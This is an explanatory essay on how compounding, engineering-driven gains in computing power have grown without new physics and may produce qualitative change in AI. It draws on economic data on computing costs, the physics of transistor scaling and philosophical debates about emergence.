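# How steady gains in computing power can produce qualitative change

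## What does the claim say?

Computing power, or compute, is the amount of calculation that a machine can perform or that a task uses. The same amount of money now buys trillions of times more compute than it did when clerks calculated tables by hand. Engineers achieved most of that gain through modest improvements, such as smaller switches, cleaner factories and slightly faster chips. Many people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) think that enough of these improvements together allow machines to do new kinds of things, not only do old things faster.

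That belief joins three statements, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Computing power has grown enormously, through engineering improvements that build on one another.
2. None of this growth needed new physics.
3. Enough growth of this kind can yield abilities that differ in kind from what came before.

Someone can accept that computing power has grown without new physics and still deny that the result differs in kind, arguing that a faster adding machine is still an adding machine. Someone else can agree that computers now do new kinds of things but expect progress to stall until physicists discover something. We can measure the growth in computing power mostly by counting, but the other parts of the claim depend heavily on how one defines "new physics" and "differ in kind".

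### The units

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch with no moving parts. The voltage at one terminal controls whether current can pass between two others. Designers wire a few transistors into a gate, a circuit that outputs a 1 or a 0 depending on the 1s and 0s that go in, and wire gates into circuits that add and multiply. Because these circuits are made of transistors, the number that fit on a chip matters. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, predicted in 1965 that this number would grow exponentially, and later said it would double roughly every two years. According to Physics World, more transistors meant both more computing power per chip and faster computing.

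The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two floating-point numbers, which the machine stores as digits and an exponent, much as scientists write 6.02 × 10²³. FLOP/s means operations per second. Ten thousand chips, each running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations in a hundred days.

Totals of that size result from the way people train AI models. A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures the error and adjusts the numbers to reduce it. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes. Researchers like it as a yardstick partly because they can calculate it. Discover Magazine reports that Sevilla and colleagues did so for 123 milestone AI systems, whereas the effects of better algorithms and larger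 datasets are hard to measure and rank. Compute isn't necessarily the main cause of progress just because it is easier to measure, and the same article also credits algorithms and data.

Mustafa Suleyman, in *The Exponential Compute Ramp*, puts the training compute of early deep-learning models at 10¹⁴ FLOP and that of the largest models of 2025 at over 10²⁶, a trillionfold increase, or twelve orders of magnitude. He starts his count in 2010, when he co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind. If all eight billion people alive each did one multiplication a second without rest, they would finish 10¹⁴ of them in about three and a half hours, but would need some 400 million years for 10²⁶.

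Steady gains in computing power become large through compounding. Suppose the computing power a dollar buys grows by 49% a year. Each year's growth applies to everything gained before it, so after ten years a dollar buys 1.49¹⁰, or about 54, times as much as at the start. If each year added only 49% of the original amount, it would buy 5.9 times as much. With compounding, the increase is about 2,900 times after twenty years and 157,000 times after thirty. The growth rate is the same every year, and the doubling time stays at about 21 months. Even a slightly lower rate makes a large difference over time. At 41% a year, which means doubling every two years, a dollar buys 32 times as much after ten years instead of 54.

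### What counts as new

New physics means physical laws or fundamental effects that nobody had established when the technology began. New materials, devices and manufacturing methods do not count. Whether computing relied on new physics therefore depends on the starting date. A history that starts with clerks in 1900 has to include new physics, because the transistor, which researchers at Bell Laboratories first built in 1947, depends on quantum mechanics, which physicists worked out in the 1920s. If the history covers only the last half century, the question is whether chipmakers have needed a physical law that was not in the textbooks when that period began.

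Quantum computers are a useful test of the definition. Their designers want hardware that exploits superposition and entanglement, operations that quantum physics already allows, according to an article from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences. So a working quantum computer would need no new physics, however odd it looked next to an ordinary chip. A critic who used "new physics" for any machine that runs on an unfamiliar physical principle would say it did, but would be disagreeing only about what the phrase means.

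Qualitative change means, roughly, a change in what anyone can do at all or in which method works best, as opposed to doing the same thing faster or more cheaply. Greater speed alone can cause such a change. If a computer takes two days to calculate tomorrow's tides, the result comes too late to use, but a computer that does the same calculation in an hour can give a harbourmaster a tide table in time.

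The sensible way to judge a claim about technology is by what people can get done in a year on a real budget. This practical standard makes the claim easier to establish, but a stricter standard, based on what is possible in principle, would make it false by definition. Any general-purpose computer can in principle run any program that another can, given enough time and memory, so by the stricter standard no increase in speed has ever produced anything new.

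### From Hegel to machine learning

The idea that a change in amount can become a change in kind is much older than computers. In *Science of Logic*, a treatise from the 1810s on the basic categories of thought, Hegel held that a thing's quantities can vary within a certain range without changing its character. Beyond that range its character changes, in a transition he called a leap. He objected to explaining such a change by how gradually it came, because he thought only the quantity changed gradually.

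Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, turned this into a law of nature and society and looked for examples. His best-known example, in *Anti-Dühring* (1877), is water, which freezes at 0 °C and boils at 100 °C even though the temperature changes gradually. Another comes from Marx. A worker produces the value of his own wages in eight hours and works four more for his employer. With two such workers, the employer can live as well as one of them. To live twice as well and put an equal sum back into the business, he needs eight workers, and Marx counts him as a capitalist only around that point. Each extra worker adds the same four hours, and the change in kind comes from what the total allows the employer to do.

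Engels also quotes Napoleon's comparison of French cavalry with the Mamelukes, who were superb riders but lacked discipline. Two Mamelukes were more than a match for three Frenchmen, a hundred of each were equal, and three hundred Frenchmen could generally beat three hundred Mamelukes. Adding riders to both sides changes which side wins. The equivalent in computing is a crossover, the level of computing power at which one method overtakes another.

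Philosophers and scientists have objected to the principle on several grounds. McTaggart (1910), in *A Commentary on Hegel's Logic*, judged Hegel's whole treatment of the subject invalid because Hegel had no right to the concept he started from. This objection concerns the derivation and doesn't affect examples such as boiling water. Engels, in *Dialectics of Nature*, expected critics to call the law true but trivial, and that complaint has some merit. He wrote there that qualitative changes can *only* occur through the addition or subtraction of matter or motion. This means that a change of kind requires a change of amount. It does not establish what the claim about computers needs, which is that a large enough change of amount will bring a change of kind.

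Boiling water is sudden, but it may be a poor example of qualitative change. In *Emergence*, a physicist's review of the subject, Ross McKenzie (2025) treats novelty as the mark of an emergent property, meaning that the system has the property and its individual parts do not. Density jumps when water turns to steam, but McKenzie sees only a quantitative difference between liquid and gas, because a suitable path of pressures and temperatures leads from one to the other without a jump. He also lists materials that acquire new properties through a smooth crossover as they cool, so a qualitative change need not be sudden.

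The modern slogan for this idea is *More Is Different*, the title of a 1972 essay by Philip Anderson, a physicist at Bell Laboratories. Anderson accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but he denied that knowing those laws is enough to reconstruct the behaviour of large collections of particles. He argued that new properties appear at each level of complexity, and that understanding them takes research as fundamental as any other.

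Anderson's simplest illustration starts with ammonia, a pyramid of one nitrogen atom and three hydrogens. At any instant one end of the molecule is electrically negative and the other positive. But the nitrogen tunnels back and forth through the triangle of hydrogens some 3 × 10¹⁰ times a second, so this asymmetry doesn't last. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and it inverts at a tenth of the rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody had seen it invert at a measurable rate. Sugar molecules, with about 40 atoms, never invert. Certain crystals keep a negative and a positive end for longer than the age of the universe. The same laws govern all of these, but only the bigger bodies have a lasting asymmetry that the laws themselves lack, which Anderson called a broken symmetry. The change is gradual, and the mathematically sharp transitions he goes on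 to discuss strictly occur only in the limit of infinitely many particles.

Anderson mentions computers only in passing, and none of this is a claim about them. He even doubted that the way complexity appears in simple physical systems is a useful parallel to the way it appears in biological and cultural ones. But his essay does bear on the phrase "no new physics", because progress within known laws can still be slow and full of surprises. Anderson was annoyed by a colleague who seemed to equate all work within known laws with device engineering, and he pointed out that physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before they explained it.

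Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, applied Anderson's phrase to AI in 2022. He used "emergence" for any qualitative change that arises from a quantitative increase in scale, and reserved "phase transition" for sharp changes. Uranium is a sharp case, since it sustains a nuclear reaction only once enough of it is packed densely together. The division of labour is a gradual one. In a small population nearly everyone must farm or hunt, but as communities grow denser, more and more people can do other work, and specialisation doesn't begin at any particular population size.

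Other writers on AI define qualitative change differently. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Wei and colleagues' definition, under which an ability of large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper links this to prediction, so an ability that improves smoothly, and could therefore have been extrapolated from smaller models, does not qualify. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) draws on the study of complex systems, where "more is different" implies that the system reorganises internally and that this shows up as a break in its earlier scaling pattern.

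If the smallest model in a family solves no problems of a certain type and the next three solve 5, 10 and 15 per cent, this could well be emergence without a phase transition in Steinhardt's usage. Under the prediction test, it no longer counts as emergence once the straight line is visible. The complex-systems test cannot be applied until somebody looks inside the models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep-learning theory, therefore includes the series of models, the tasks and the scoring rule in its definition of emergence, and does not use the word as an explanation.

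### A modest reading and a strong one

The modest version of the claim is that some large increases in computing power have changed what is possible. The strong version adds that further increases will do so again, and that nobody can foresee at what points. A person can accept one of these additions without the other. Suleyman, an AI executive with a stake in the answer, is sure that computing power will keep growing and that progress in AI will follow, but his argument doesn't depend on surprises. Steinhardt put more weight on surprises, which he took as a reason not to rely on extrapolated trends alone.

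A change in kind can be predictable. McKenzie finds that nobody has shown that novelty requires unpredictability, and Engels, who insisted on leaps, was proud of how well chemists could predict them. His favourite case was Dmitri Mendeleev, who noticed a gap in the table of elements and described the missing element's properties in advance. He was very nearly right, as Lecoq de Boisbaudran's discovery of gallium showed a few years later. Whether anyone has a similarly regular pattern from which to predict changes in AI is a separate question from whether larger models differ in kind.

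The two readings also need different evidence. One well-documented case in any field would be enough to support the modest reading. The strong reading requires computing power to keep growing, so the relevant evidence includes how much more growth the known laws of physics allow, as well as whether engineers achieved past gains without new laws.

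## How much has computing power grown?

The economist William Nordhaus compiled the most detailed long-run record in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). He gathered prices and speeds for 253 devices, from early calculators to the personal computers of 2006, and rated their computing power relative to calculation by hand. One unit is the computing power of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two of them in 80 seconds.

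On this scale, speed rose by a factor of about two trillion between 1850 and 2006. The cost of a fixed amount of calculation, after inflation, fell by a factor of about seven trillion. Relative to wages, it fell even more, by a factor of about 73 trillion, because wages rose faster than prices. Nordhaus gives a slightly wider range in his abstract, 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion, than in his detailed results.

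Very little of this gain came before the Second World War. In 1909 the Burroughs Adding Machine Company advertised that a clerk with its machine could do nine minutes of adding in a minute and a half. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, an abacus champion still beat the US Army's best calculator operator in Japan, averaging 75 seconds to add 50 numbers while the operator averaged 120. Nordhaus estimates that the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk. Progress up to the 1940s averaged around 3% a year, probably close to the average for the whole economy.

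The trend then broke, most likely in 1944 according to Nordhaus's statistical test, although neighbouring years fit nearly as well. The break coincided with the move from mechanical calculators to the first recognisable computers. From 1945 to 2006, computing power per dollar grew by 45% a year with continuous compounding, or about 57% over each full year. Growth slowed to about 24% a year between 1975 and 1985, for reasons Nordhaus could not explain, but in the following decade computing power per dollar more than doubled every year.

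### Several kinds of machine, then one

Nordhaus divides the history of computing into seven stages. People first calculated by hand, then with mechanical and later electromechanical calculators. Around 1940 engineers built machines from relays, which are switches moved by electromagnets, and then from vacuum tubes, which control a current without moving parts. Transistors began to replace tubes in the late 1950s. The last stage began in 1971 with the microprocessor, a complete processor on one chip.

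His medians for five of the periods show how much of the gain came from the older technologies and how much from the newer ones. A clerk working at the standard pace would take 278 hours to finish a million units of calculation.

| Period | Speed (hand calculation = 1) | Cost of a million units of calculation (2006 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand calculation | 1 | 458 |
| 1900–1939 | 18 | 92 |
| 1940–1949 | 1,670 | 26 |
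| 1970–1979 | 75 million | 0.0006 |
| 2000–2006 | 839 billion | 0.00000000014 |

The cost of computing fell by a factor of only 18 between hand calculation and the 1940s, then by about 43,000 between the 1940s and the 1970s, and by another 4.3 million between the 1970s and the early 2000s. Measured in orders of magnitude, slightly more than half of the decline came in the last period.

The last step is also the clearest evidence that steady engineering is enough. New kinds of switch, including the transistor, which depends on quantum mechanics, could explain much of the earlier gain, but they are a much weaker explanation for the gain after 1971. Nordhaus points out that the gains of the last three decades in his study came from improving one underlying technology. The machines used a stored-program design from the 1940s, and their processors descended from a single Intel chip, the 4004.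 The division isn't exact, because his 1970s group still includes some computers built from separate transistors.

Speed accounts for only part of the fall in cost. The median machine of 2000–2006 was about 11,000 times as fast as that of the 1970s, and the remaining factor of nearly 400 came from cheaper machines. The medians imply that an hour on a typical computer cost around $160 in the 1970s and around 40 cents in the early 2000s, in 2006 dollars.

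### Why the total is uncertain

No single test covers the whole period. Nordhaus measured the earliest devices by how long they took to add numbers. For computers from the Second World War to about 1975, he used a formula by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation, which also counts memory, word length and the time needed to get data in and out. For recent machines he used benchmarks, which are standard sets of programs that testers run and time. One of these, SPEC2000, includes programs that play chess, recognise faces and simulate car crashes.

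To join two tests into one series, a researcher finds machines that have scores on both and uses the ratio of those scores to convert one scale to the other. This works well if machines improve at the same pace on both tests, but often they don't. Nordhaus and his assistant Eric Weese compared two benchmarks on the same 30 personal computers over eleven months. Performance per dollar improved at an annual rate of 38% on one and 24% on the other, and the publishers could not explain the difference. Between 1992 and 2002, Nordhaus's own index grew at 62% a year and an alternative built from *PC World* magazine's tests grew at 52%. Over ten years, that difference in growth rates produces a gap of a factor of 2.7. Over sixty years, it would produce a factor of about 400.

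The measured growth rate depends just as much on which operation is counted. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) reports two estimates that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom made from one set of prices. When they counted machine instructions, the amount a dollar bought rose tenfold every 5.6 years. When they counted floating-point operations, a tenfold rise took 7.7 years. Over six decades, the first rate gives a gain roughly 800 times as large as the second.

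Nordhaus checked his linked index against a direct comparison. A colleague had a 1.7 GHz Dell computer perform a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications, which took 315 and 60 seconds respectively. This made the machine 470 billion times as powerful as hand calculation, compared with 410 billion by the index, so the links introduced little error for plain arithmetic. Published estimates for the oldest devices differ by as much as a factor of three, but an error of that size hardly matters to a total in the trillions. Even if the whole index were wrong by a factor of a thousand, computing would still have become billions of times cheaper.

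For tasks other than arithmetic, the growth in computing power often can't be measured. No clerk in 1850 could have simulated a car crash at any price, so nobody can say how many times cheaper the simulation has become. Nordhaus concludes that his index, if anything, understates the gain. The index tracks the cost of the tasks in each test, and a task that becomes possible for the first time is just added to the next version of the test, so the index barely reflects qualitative changes.

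A trillionfold gain in computing power does not mean that people get a trillion times as much benefit from it. Nordhaus expects the value of an extra calculation to have fallen about as fast as its cost. Computers, software and office equipment made up only 0.1% of the American capital stock in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000, which helps explain why rapid progress in computing mattered to the wider economy only late in the century.

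### What Moore's law counts

Moore's law was originally about the number of components on a chip, though people often quote it as a rule about the speed or price of computers. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) asked how many components a chip should have to minimize the cost of each one. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, but it also lowers the share of chips that work, so beyond some point the cost per component rises. In 1965 that cost was lowest at about 50 components per chip. This number had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore expected it to keep doubling for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 by 1975. According to *1965*, the Computer History Museum's short history of the prediction, he extrapolated from five data points.

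Ten years later, Moore (1975) reported in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* that complexity had approximately doubled every year, roughly as forecast, though he was now counting components on the most complex chips rather than on those with the lowest cost per component. He expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade, because designers had little wasted space left to remove.

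The popular version of Moore's law, a doubling every 18 months, comes from David House, a colleague of Moore's at Intel, who was describing chip performance. Nordhaus attributes the figure to Moore, but Moore's 1975 text gives a doubling time of two years. Over twenty years, doubling every 18 months produces about ten times as much growth as doubling every two years.

Transistor counts have been an unreliable guide to speed. Nordhaus found that from 1982 to 2001, computing power grew 18% a year faster than Moore's law would indicate. But Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that processor performance improved more slowly than a two-year doubling throughout the period since 1998. The cost of computing, a separate measure, had been falling fast for two decades before Moore first wrote about chips.

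### Has the fall in cost slowed?

Diane Coyle and Lucy Hampton, economists at Cambridge, set out to extend Nordhaus's series to 2022. They began with central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, and matched benchmark scores to the chips' launch prices. They used four SPEC measures, which cover the speed of completing a single task and the number of tasks completed in a given time, each for integer and floating-point arithmetic.

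Averaged over the four measures, the cost of computing fell by about 36% a year from 2000 to 2005, 19% a year from 2005 to 2015, and only 3% a year from 2015 to 2022. (Coyle and Hampton give these rates as base-10 logarithms, which look much smaller.) The 3% figure probably exaggerates the slowdown, because on one measure, the time to finish a single floating-point task, the cost rose by about 15% a year. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand for AI hardware and the chip shortages after 2020 may have contributed. Without that measure, the average fall since 2015 would be about 9% a year, still much slower than before.

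It is harder to say when the slowdown began. In the working paper, Coyle and Hampton place it in the mid-2010s and "not earlier", yet their estimates show a statistically significant slowdown after 2005 on three of the four measures. In the abstract of the journal version, *21st century progress in computing* (2023), they date it to 2010. Their method cannot determine the date because they chose the possible turning points, 2005 and 2015, in advance.

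The cost of computing has fallen faster on graphics processing units (GPUs) than on CPUs. Engineers designed GPUs to draw video images, which requires many simple calculations at once. Training an AI model does too, so AI researchers adopted them. The cost of GPU computing fell by about 28% a year from 2006 to 2015 and 17% a year from 2015 to 2022. Over the whole sixteen years, it fell roughly seventyfold, while the cost of CPU computing fell roughly eightfold.

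The size of the overall slowdown therefore depends on how much computing has moved to GPUs. Coyle and Hampton had no data on quantities, so they tried several assumptions. If GPUs made up 5% of computing by the end of the period, the combined cost fell by about 4% a year after 2015. If they made up half, it fell by about 17% a year. The evidence for a slowdown in general-purpose processors is strong, but the slowdown was much milder for people whose work runs well on GPUs.

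### Chips for AI

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. For each quarter, it estimated how many of each chip companies bought, multiplied by each chip's performance, and divided the total by the money spent, so popular chips count for more than rare ones.

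The 49% figure averages a period of slow growth and a period of fast growth. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell, a new generation of chips from the American company Nvidia. Two Blackwell models went from none of the spending that Epoch tracked in the third quarter of 2024 to nearly four-fifths of it at the end of 2025. Because these three years include only one major change of chip generation, they are a weak basis for predicting the next three.

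Epoch's comparison of two Nvidia chips covers a longer period. The GB300, which buyers began to receive in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016, after inflation, but delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Using unrounded numbers, Epoch calculates that performance per dollar rose by a factor of 37, which is also about 49% a year over nine years. Two chips cannot establish a trend, but the agreement suggests that the average since 2023 isn't just a product of the dates chosen.

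Cheaper performance explains only a small part of the recent growth in AI computing. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, performance per dollar rose about 2.5 times, while quarterly spending on the chips in Epoch AI's data rose about sixteenfold, from $3.8 billion to $60 billion. These increases imply that buyers acquired about 40 times as much computing power per quarter by the end of the period. Training compute for leading language models has also grown faster than performance per dollar, increasing fivefold a year since 2020 according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Companies cannot multiply their budgets at this rate indefinitely, but performance per dollar can improve without a larger budget.

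### Peak speed and useful speed

Epoch's performance figures come from manufacturers' specifications, which give the number of operations a chip could perform per second if nothing slowed it down. Nordhaus mostly used test results, as did Coyle and Hampton, so their series cannot be joined directly to Epoch's.

A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits, or binary digits, it uses for each number. A four-bit number can take only sixteen values, which is enough for some AI work but too few for most scientific simulation. For a system of 72 GB300 chips, Nvidia lists up to 1,440 petaFLOPS (a petaFLOPS is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) with four-bit numbers, 360 with 16-bit numbers, 6 with standard 32-bit numbers and 0.1 with 64-bit numbers. Epoch adjusts for these differences by multiplying the number of operations by the number of bits. This counts a four-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one, although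 their relative usefulness depends on the program.

Performance can rise in one format while falling in another. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* (2025), the design used in the GB300 offers up to 50% more four-bit performance than its predecessor but less 64-bit performance. A laboratory that needs 64-bit arithmetic for its simulations would not see anything like a 200-fold gain over the P100.

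Comparing chips by price is also difficult. Epoch uses one representative price for most chips and leaves out the cost of the server. For the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, it uses what the companies pay to have them made, but for Nvidia's chips it uses the sale price, which includes a large profit margin. The Google chip that looks best in Epoch's data has about two and a half times the GB300's performance per dollar, but part of that lead comes from this difference in pricing.

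Even when the number format suits the task, a chip can only work on data that has reached it. Nvidia lists the GB300's peak speed as 15 petaFLOPS in its four-bit format and its memory bandwidth as eight trillion bytes a second. To keep the chip fully busy, a program must perform nearly 1,900 operations on every byte it fetches. Multiplying large tables of numbers, which makes up most of the work in training an AI model, can come close to the peak because each number is used in many multiplications. Adding two long lists of numbers is far slower because each addition needs two new four-bit numbers, or one byte. The memory can therefore supply enough data for only eight trillion additions a second, about 0.05% of the advertised peak.

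## How did computers improve without new physics?

The transistor, invented in 1947, relied on a theory of solids that physicists had outlined by the early 1930s. Quantum mechanics limits the electrons in a crystal to certain ranges of energy, called bands. In pure silicon, almost every electron is in a full band, where it cannot carry a current, and a gap separates that band from the nearly empty one above. Replacing a few silicon atoms with phosphorus adds electrons that are free to move, while replacing them with boron leaves vacancies that behave like moving positive charges.

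Modern chips use a different device from the one of 1947, the field-effect transistor. Inventors had tried to patent it in the 1920s, and Bell Laboratories first made its modern silicon form around 1960. It has a silicon channel with a contact at each end. A thin insulating layer separates the channel from a metal electrode above it, called the gate. A voltage on the gate attracts charge to the silicon underneath, and the channel starts to conduct. Processors have relied on this switch since the early 1970s, so the gains of the last half century came from making the switches smaller, fitting more of them on each chip and using more of each chip's capacity.

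### Why smaller was also faster

Shrinking a transistor saves space. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM showed that it could also make the transistor faster without making the chip hotter, provided that the voltage was reduced too. The electric field inside a transistor is the voltage divided by the distance over which it acts. If the distance falls and the voltage doesn't, the field rises and eventually damages the insulator. Dennard's rule is to divide every length and the voltage by the same factor, k, which leaves the field unchanged.

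The other benefits follow from this. The gate's capacitance, meaning the charge it holds per volt, is proportional to its area divided by the thickness of the insulator. The area falls by a factor of k² and the thickness by k, so the capacitance falls by k. The current through the channel also falls by k, because each volt attracts k times as much charge per unit area through the thinner insulator, but the voltage that attracts the charge and the voltage that drives it along the channel both fall by k. The time a transistor takes to switch is roughly the charge it must move divided by the current. That charge is capacitance times voltage, so it falls by k². Since the current falls by k, the switching time also falls by k, and the clock can run k times as fast.

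Each switch uses energy proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, which falls by a factor of k³. With k times as many switches per second, the power per transistor falls by a factor of k². But k² times as many transistors fit into the same area, so the power per unit area stays the same. Chipmakers usually aimed for a k of about 1.4, because that doubles the number of transistors.

| Quantity | Multiplied by | With k = 1.4 |
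|---|---|---|
| Lengths and voltage | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Capacitance and current | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Switching delay | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Energy per switch | 1/k³ | 0.36 |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 0.51 |
| Transistors per unit area | k² | 1.96 |
| Power per unit area | 1 | 1.00 |

A chip of the same size and power therefore had twice as many transistors, each about 40% faster, so it could perform 2.7 times as many switching operations per second. Five rounds of this multiply the number of operations per second by about 156.

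Real chips followed the rule loosely. According to the Soft Machines essay *Moore's Law, past and future*, the length used to label each chip generation fell from 1.5 micrometres in 1982 to 90 nanometres in 2002, a factor of about 17. Under Dennard's rule, clock speeds should have risen by the same factor, but they rose about 400 times, from about 5 MHz in the IBM PC of 1981 to about 2 GHz in 2000. Designers gained part of the extra speed by splitting each instruction into shorter stages, so that the clock could tick more often, and part by keeping the voltage higher than the rule allowed, which made transistors faster but hotter. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) records that the power chips consumed rose exponentially for years.

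Buyers got most of the benefit without changing their software, because a program written for one processor would usually run faster on its successor. In *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Leiserson (2018) compares two Apple computers with similar prices. The Apple II of 1977 cost $1,395, had a 1 MHz clock and handled eight bits at a time. The Power Macintosh G5 of 2004 cost $1,499, had a 1.8 GHz clock and handled 64 bits at a time. According to the National Research Council, the speed of a program that does one thing at a time grew by more than 50% a year until about 2004.

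### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor that is off still lets a little current through. Heat makes electrons move randomly, and at any moment a few have enough energy to cross the barrier that blocks the channel. The number that do falls exponentially as the barrier rises. At room temperature, the leakage drops at best tenfold for every 60 millivolts that the gate voltage is below the threshold, the voltage at which the channel starts to conduct. That figure depends on temperature, so shrinking the transistor doesn't improve it.

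With a threshold of 300 millivolts, turning the gate off can cut the current by a factor of up to 100,000. Halving the threshold increases the leakage by a factor of about 300, which is too much for a chip with a billion transistors. Slides from the National Research Council (2011) give the lowest workable threshold as 200 to 300 millivolts. They give the supply voltage as at least three times the threshold, because a transistor needs a voltage well above the threshold to switch quickly. These figures imply a minimum supply voltage of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 volts.

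Once the voltage is stuck, shrinking transistors increases the heat a chip produces per unit area. Suppose a chipmaker shrinks everything by a factor of 1.4 and leaves the voltage and clock speed unchanged. The energy per switch falls by only a factor of 1.4, since only the capacitance has changed, while the number of transistors per unit area doubles. The chip therefore produces 40% more heat per unit area. If the clock also runs 40% faster, the heat per unit area doubles, and after three such generations it would be eight times as high.

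Chipmakers ran into this around 2005. Intel cancelled two processors, Tejas and Jayhawk, in 2004, and clock speeds levelled off at a few gigahertz. Fifteen years later, according to Nintil's *Progress in semiconductors, or Moore's law is not dead yet*, Intel's fastest desktop chips still ran at only about 5 GHz, and even enthusiasts who cooled their processors with liquid nitrogen could reach only about 9 GHz. Heat was the main reason, but signals also take time to travel along wires, which have not sped up as transistors have. In addition, a processor may wait hundreds of clock cycles for data from main memory, and a faster clock raises the number of cycles without shortening the wait.

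### How transistors kept shrinking

Moore's law continued after Dennard scaling ended. Transistors kept shrinking, but this no longer made them much faster, and each reduction in size took more work.

A gate that touches a very short channel only from above can't fully control it, so current can leak underneath even when the transistor is off. In 2012, according to Soft Machines, chipmakers began to turn the channel on its side, so that it stands up from the chip like a fin, with the gate wrapped around it. In the newest designs, the channel is a stack of tiny wires or sheets, and the gate surrounds each one completely. These transistors still work by the field effect, but the gate controls the channel better.

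Another difficulty was drawing the patterns. Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a mask onto a light-sensitive coating, and the wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. Through the 2010s they used ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and drew lines much narrower than that, partly by exposing the same layer several times. For the generation that arrived in 2020, they used extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. This light comes from a hot metal plasma, and because lenses would absorb it, the machine must focus it with mirrors alone. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes these machines, and each costs more than $100 million. In 2011 the National Research Council had warned that the industry would soon need extreme ultraviolet light or something equally expensive, and that few companies would be able to afford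 it.

Names of chip generations such as "5 nm" and "2 nm" no longer describe the length of anything on the chip, and Soft Machines treats them purely as marketing. A better measure of progress is the smallest area that one transistor can occupy, which the essay estimates by multiplying the distance between neighbouring gates by the distance between neighbouring wires. By this measure, transistor density doubled every 2.2 years from 1994 to 2002. Progress then slowed slightly until 2009, after which the fin-shaped transistor kept it going for about another decade. The "2 nm" process introduced in 2025 by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, confirms that progress has slowed markedly.

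Nintil concluded the opposite in 2020, that Moore's law in its original sense "continues unabated". The disagreement is partly about dates, since the clearest evidence of a slowdown came later, and partly about what to count. The number of transistors in a product can keep growing after density stalls, because manufacturers can make the silicon bigger or put several pieces in one package. In *The end of Moore's Law?*, an essay for the OECD, Kressel reports that people in the industry expected density to double over the following ten years, compared with 32-fold growth at the old pace.

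### More work from each transistor

If a processor can't run faster without overheating, its designers can make it do more in each clock cycle. A modern processor works on several instructions at once, predicts which instructions will come next, and starts on them early. Nintil compares a 3.2 GHz Pentium 4 with a later Intel chip that reaches 5 GHz. On the same single-core test, the later chip scored 9.2 times as high with a clock only 1.6 times as fast, so it did nearly six times as much per cycle. But these techniques have limits, and a processor that already predicts correctly 95% of the time has very little left to gain from better prediction.

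Chipmakers also put several complete processors, called cores, on one chip to get more work done with the same power. A faster clock needs a higher voltage, and power is proportional to the clock speed times the voltage squared, so power rises roughly with the cube of the speed. If the voltage can be lowered along with the clock speed, a core running at 80% of full speed uses about half the power. Two such cores can then do 1.6 times the work of one full-speed core while using about the same power.

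Extra cores speed up a program only if it divides into parts that can run at the same time. If a tenth of the program has to run in sequence, adding cores can never make it more than ten times faster, because that tenth still takes as long as before. With 18 cores the limit is 6.7 times, and with 64 it is 8.8. This limit, known as Amdahl's law, is why a processor with many cores often feels no faster when opening a web page. It matters much less for weather simulation or AI training, where there is so much data to divide that the sequential part becomes a small share of the work.

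GPUs take this trade much further. A conventional core devotes a large share of its transistors to predicting, reordering and fetching instructions, so that a single task finishes quickly. A GPU has thousands of simple arithmetic units, and groups of them carry out the same instruction on different numbers. Each task runs more slowly, but the GPU does far more work in total. Tao Schardl, one of Leiserson's colleagues, estimates in MIT CSAIL's *if transistors can’t get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter* that hardware built for a particular field can run that field's programs tens to hundreds of times faster. The same hardware may be useless for anything else, however.

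AI chips are even more specialised. Most of the computation in AI training is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, so Nvidia and others added circuits that multiply small matrices in a single instruction. Fetching and decoding an instruction can take more energy than the arithmetic itself, so doing many multiplications with one instruction reduces the energy needed for each.

Lower precision also helps. A multiplying circuit works much like long multiplication, combining every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so its size grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. Halving the number of digits lets about four circuits fit in the space of one. Each number also takes half as much memory and half as long to move. Training can tolerate the rounding errors because it adjusts a model in many small steps and the errors largely average out, although designers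 usually keep the running totals in a more precise format.

These changes are hard to separate because one new chip often includes several of them. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that the speed of AI chips grew by 36% a year even with the number format fixed at 16 bits, or about 22-fold in a decade. Matrix units and shorter number formats added to that. According to Soft Machines, smaller transistors account for only a fraction of the advantage that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has over earlier chips, and better ways of representing numbers and doing arithmetic with them account for much of the rest.

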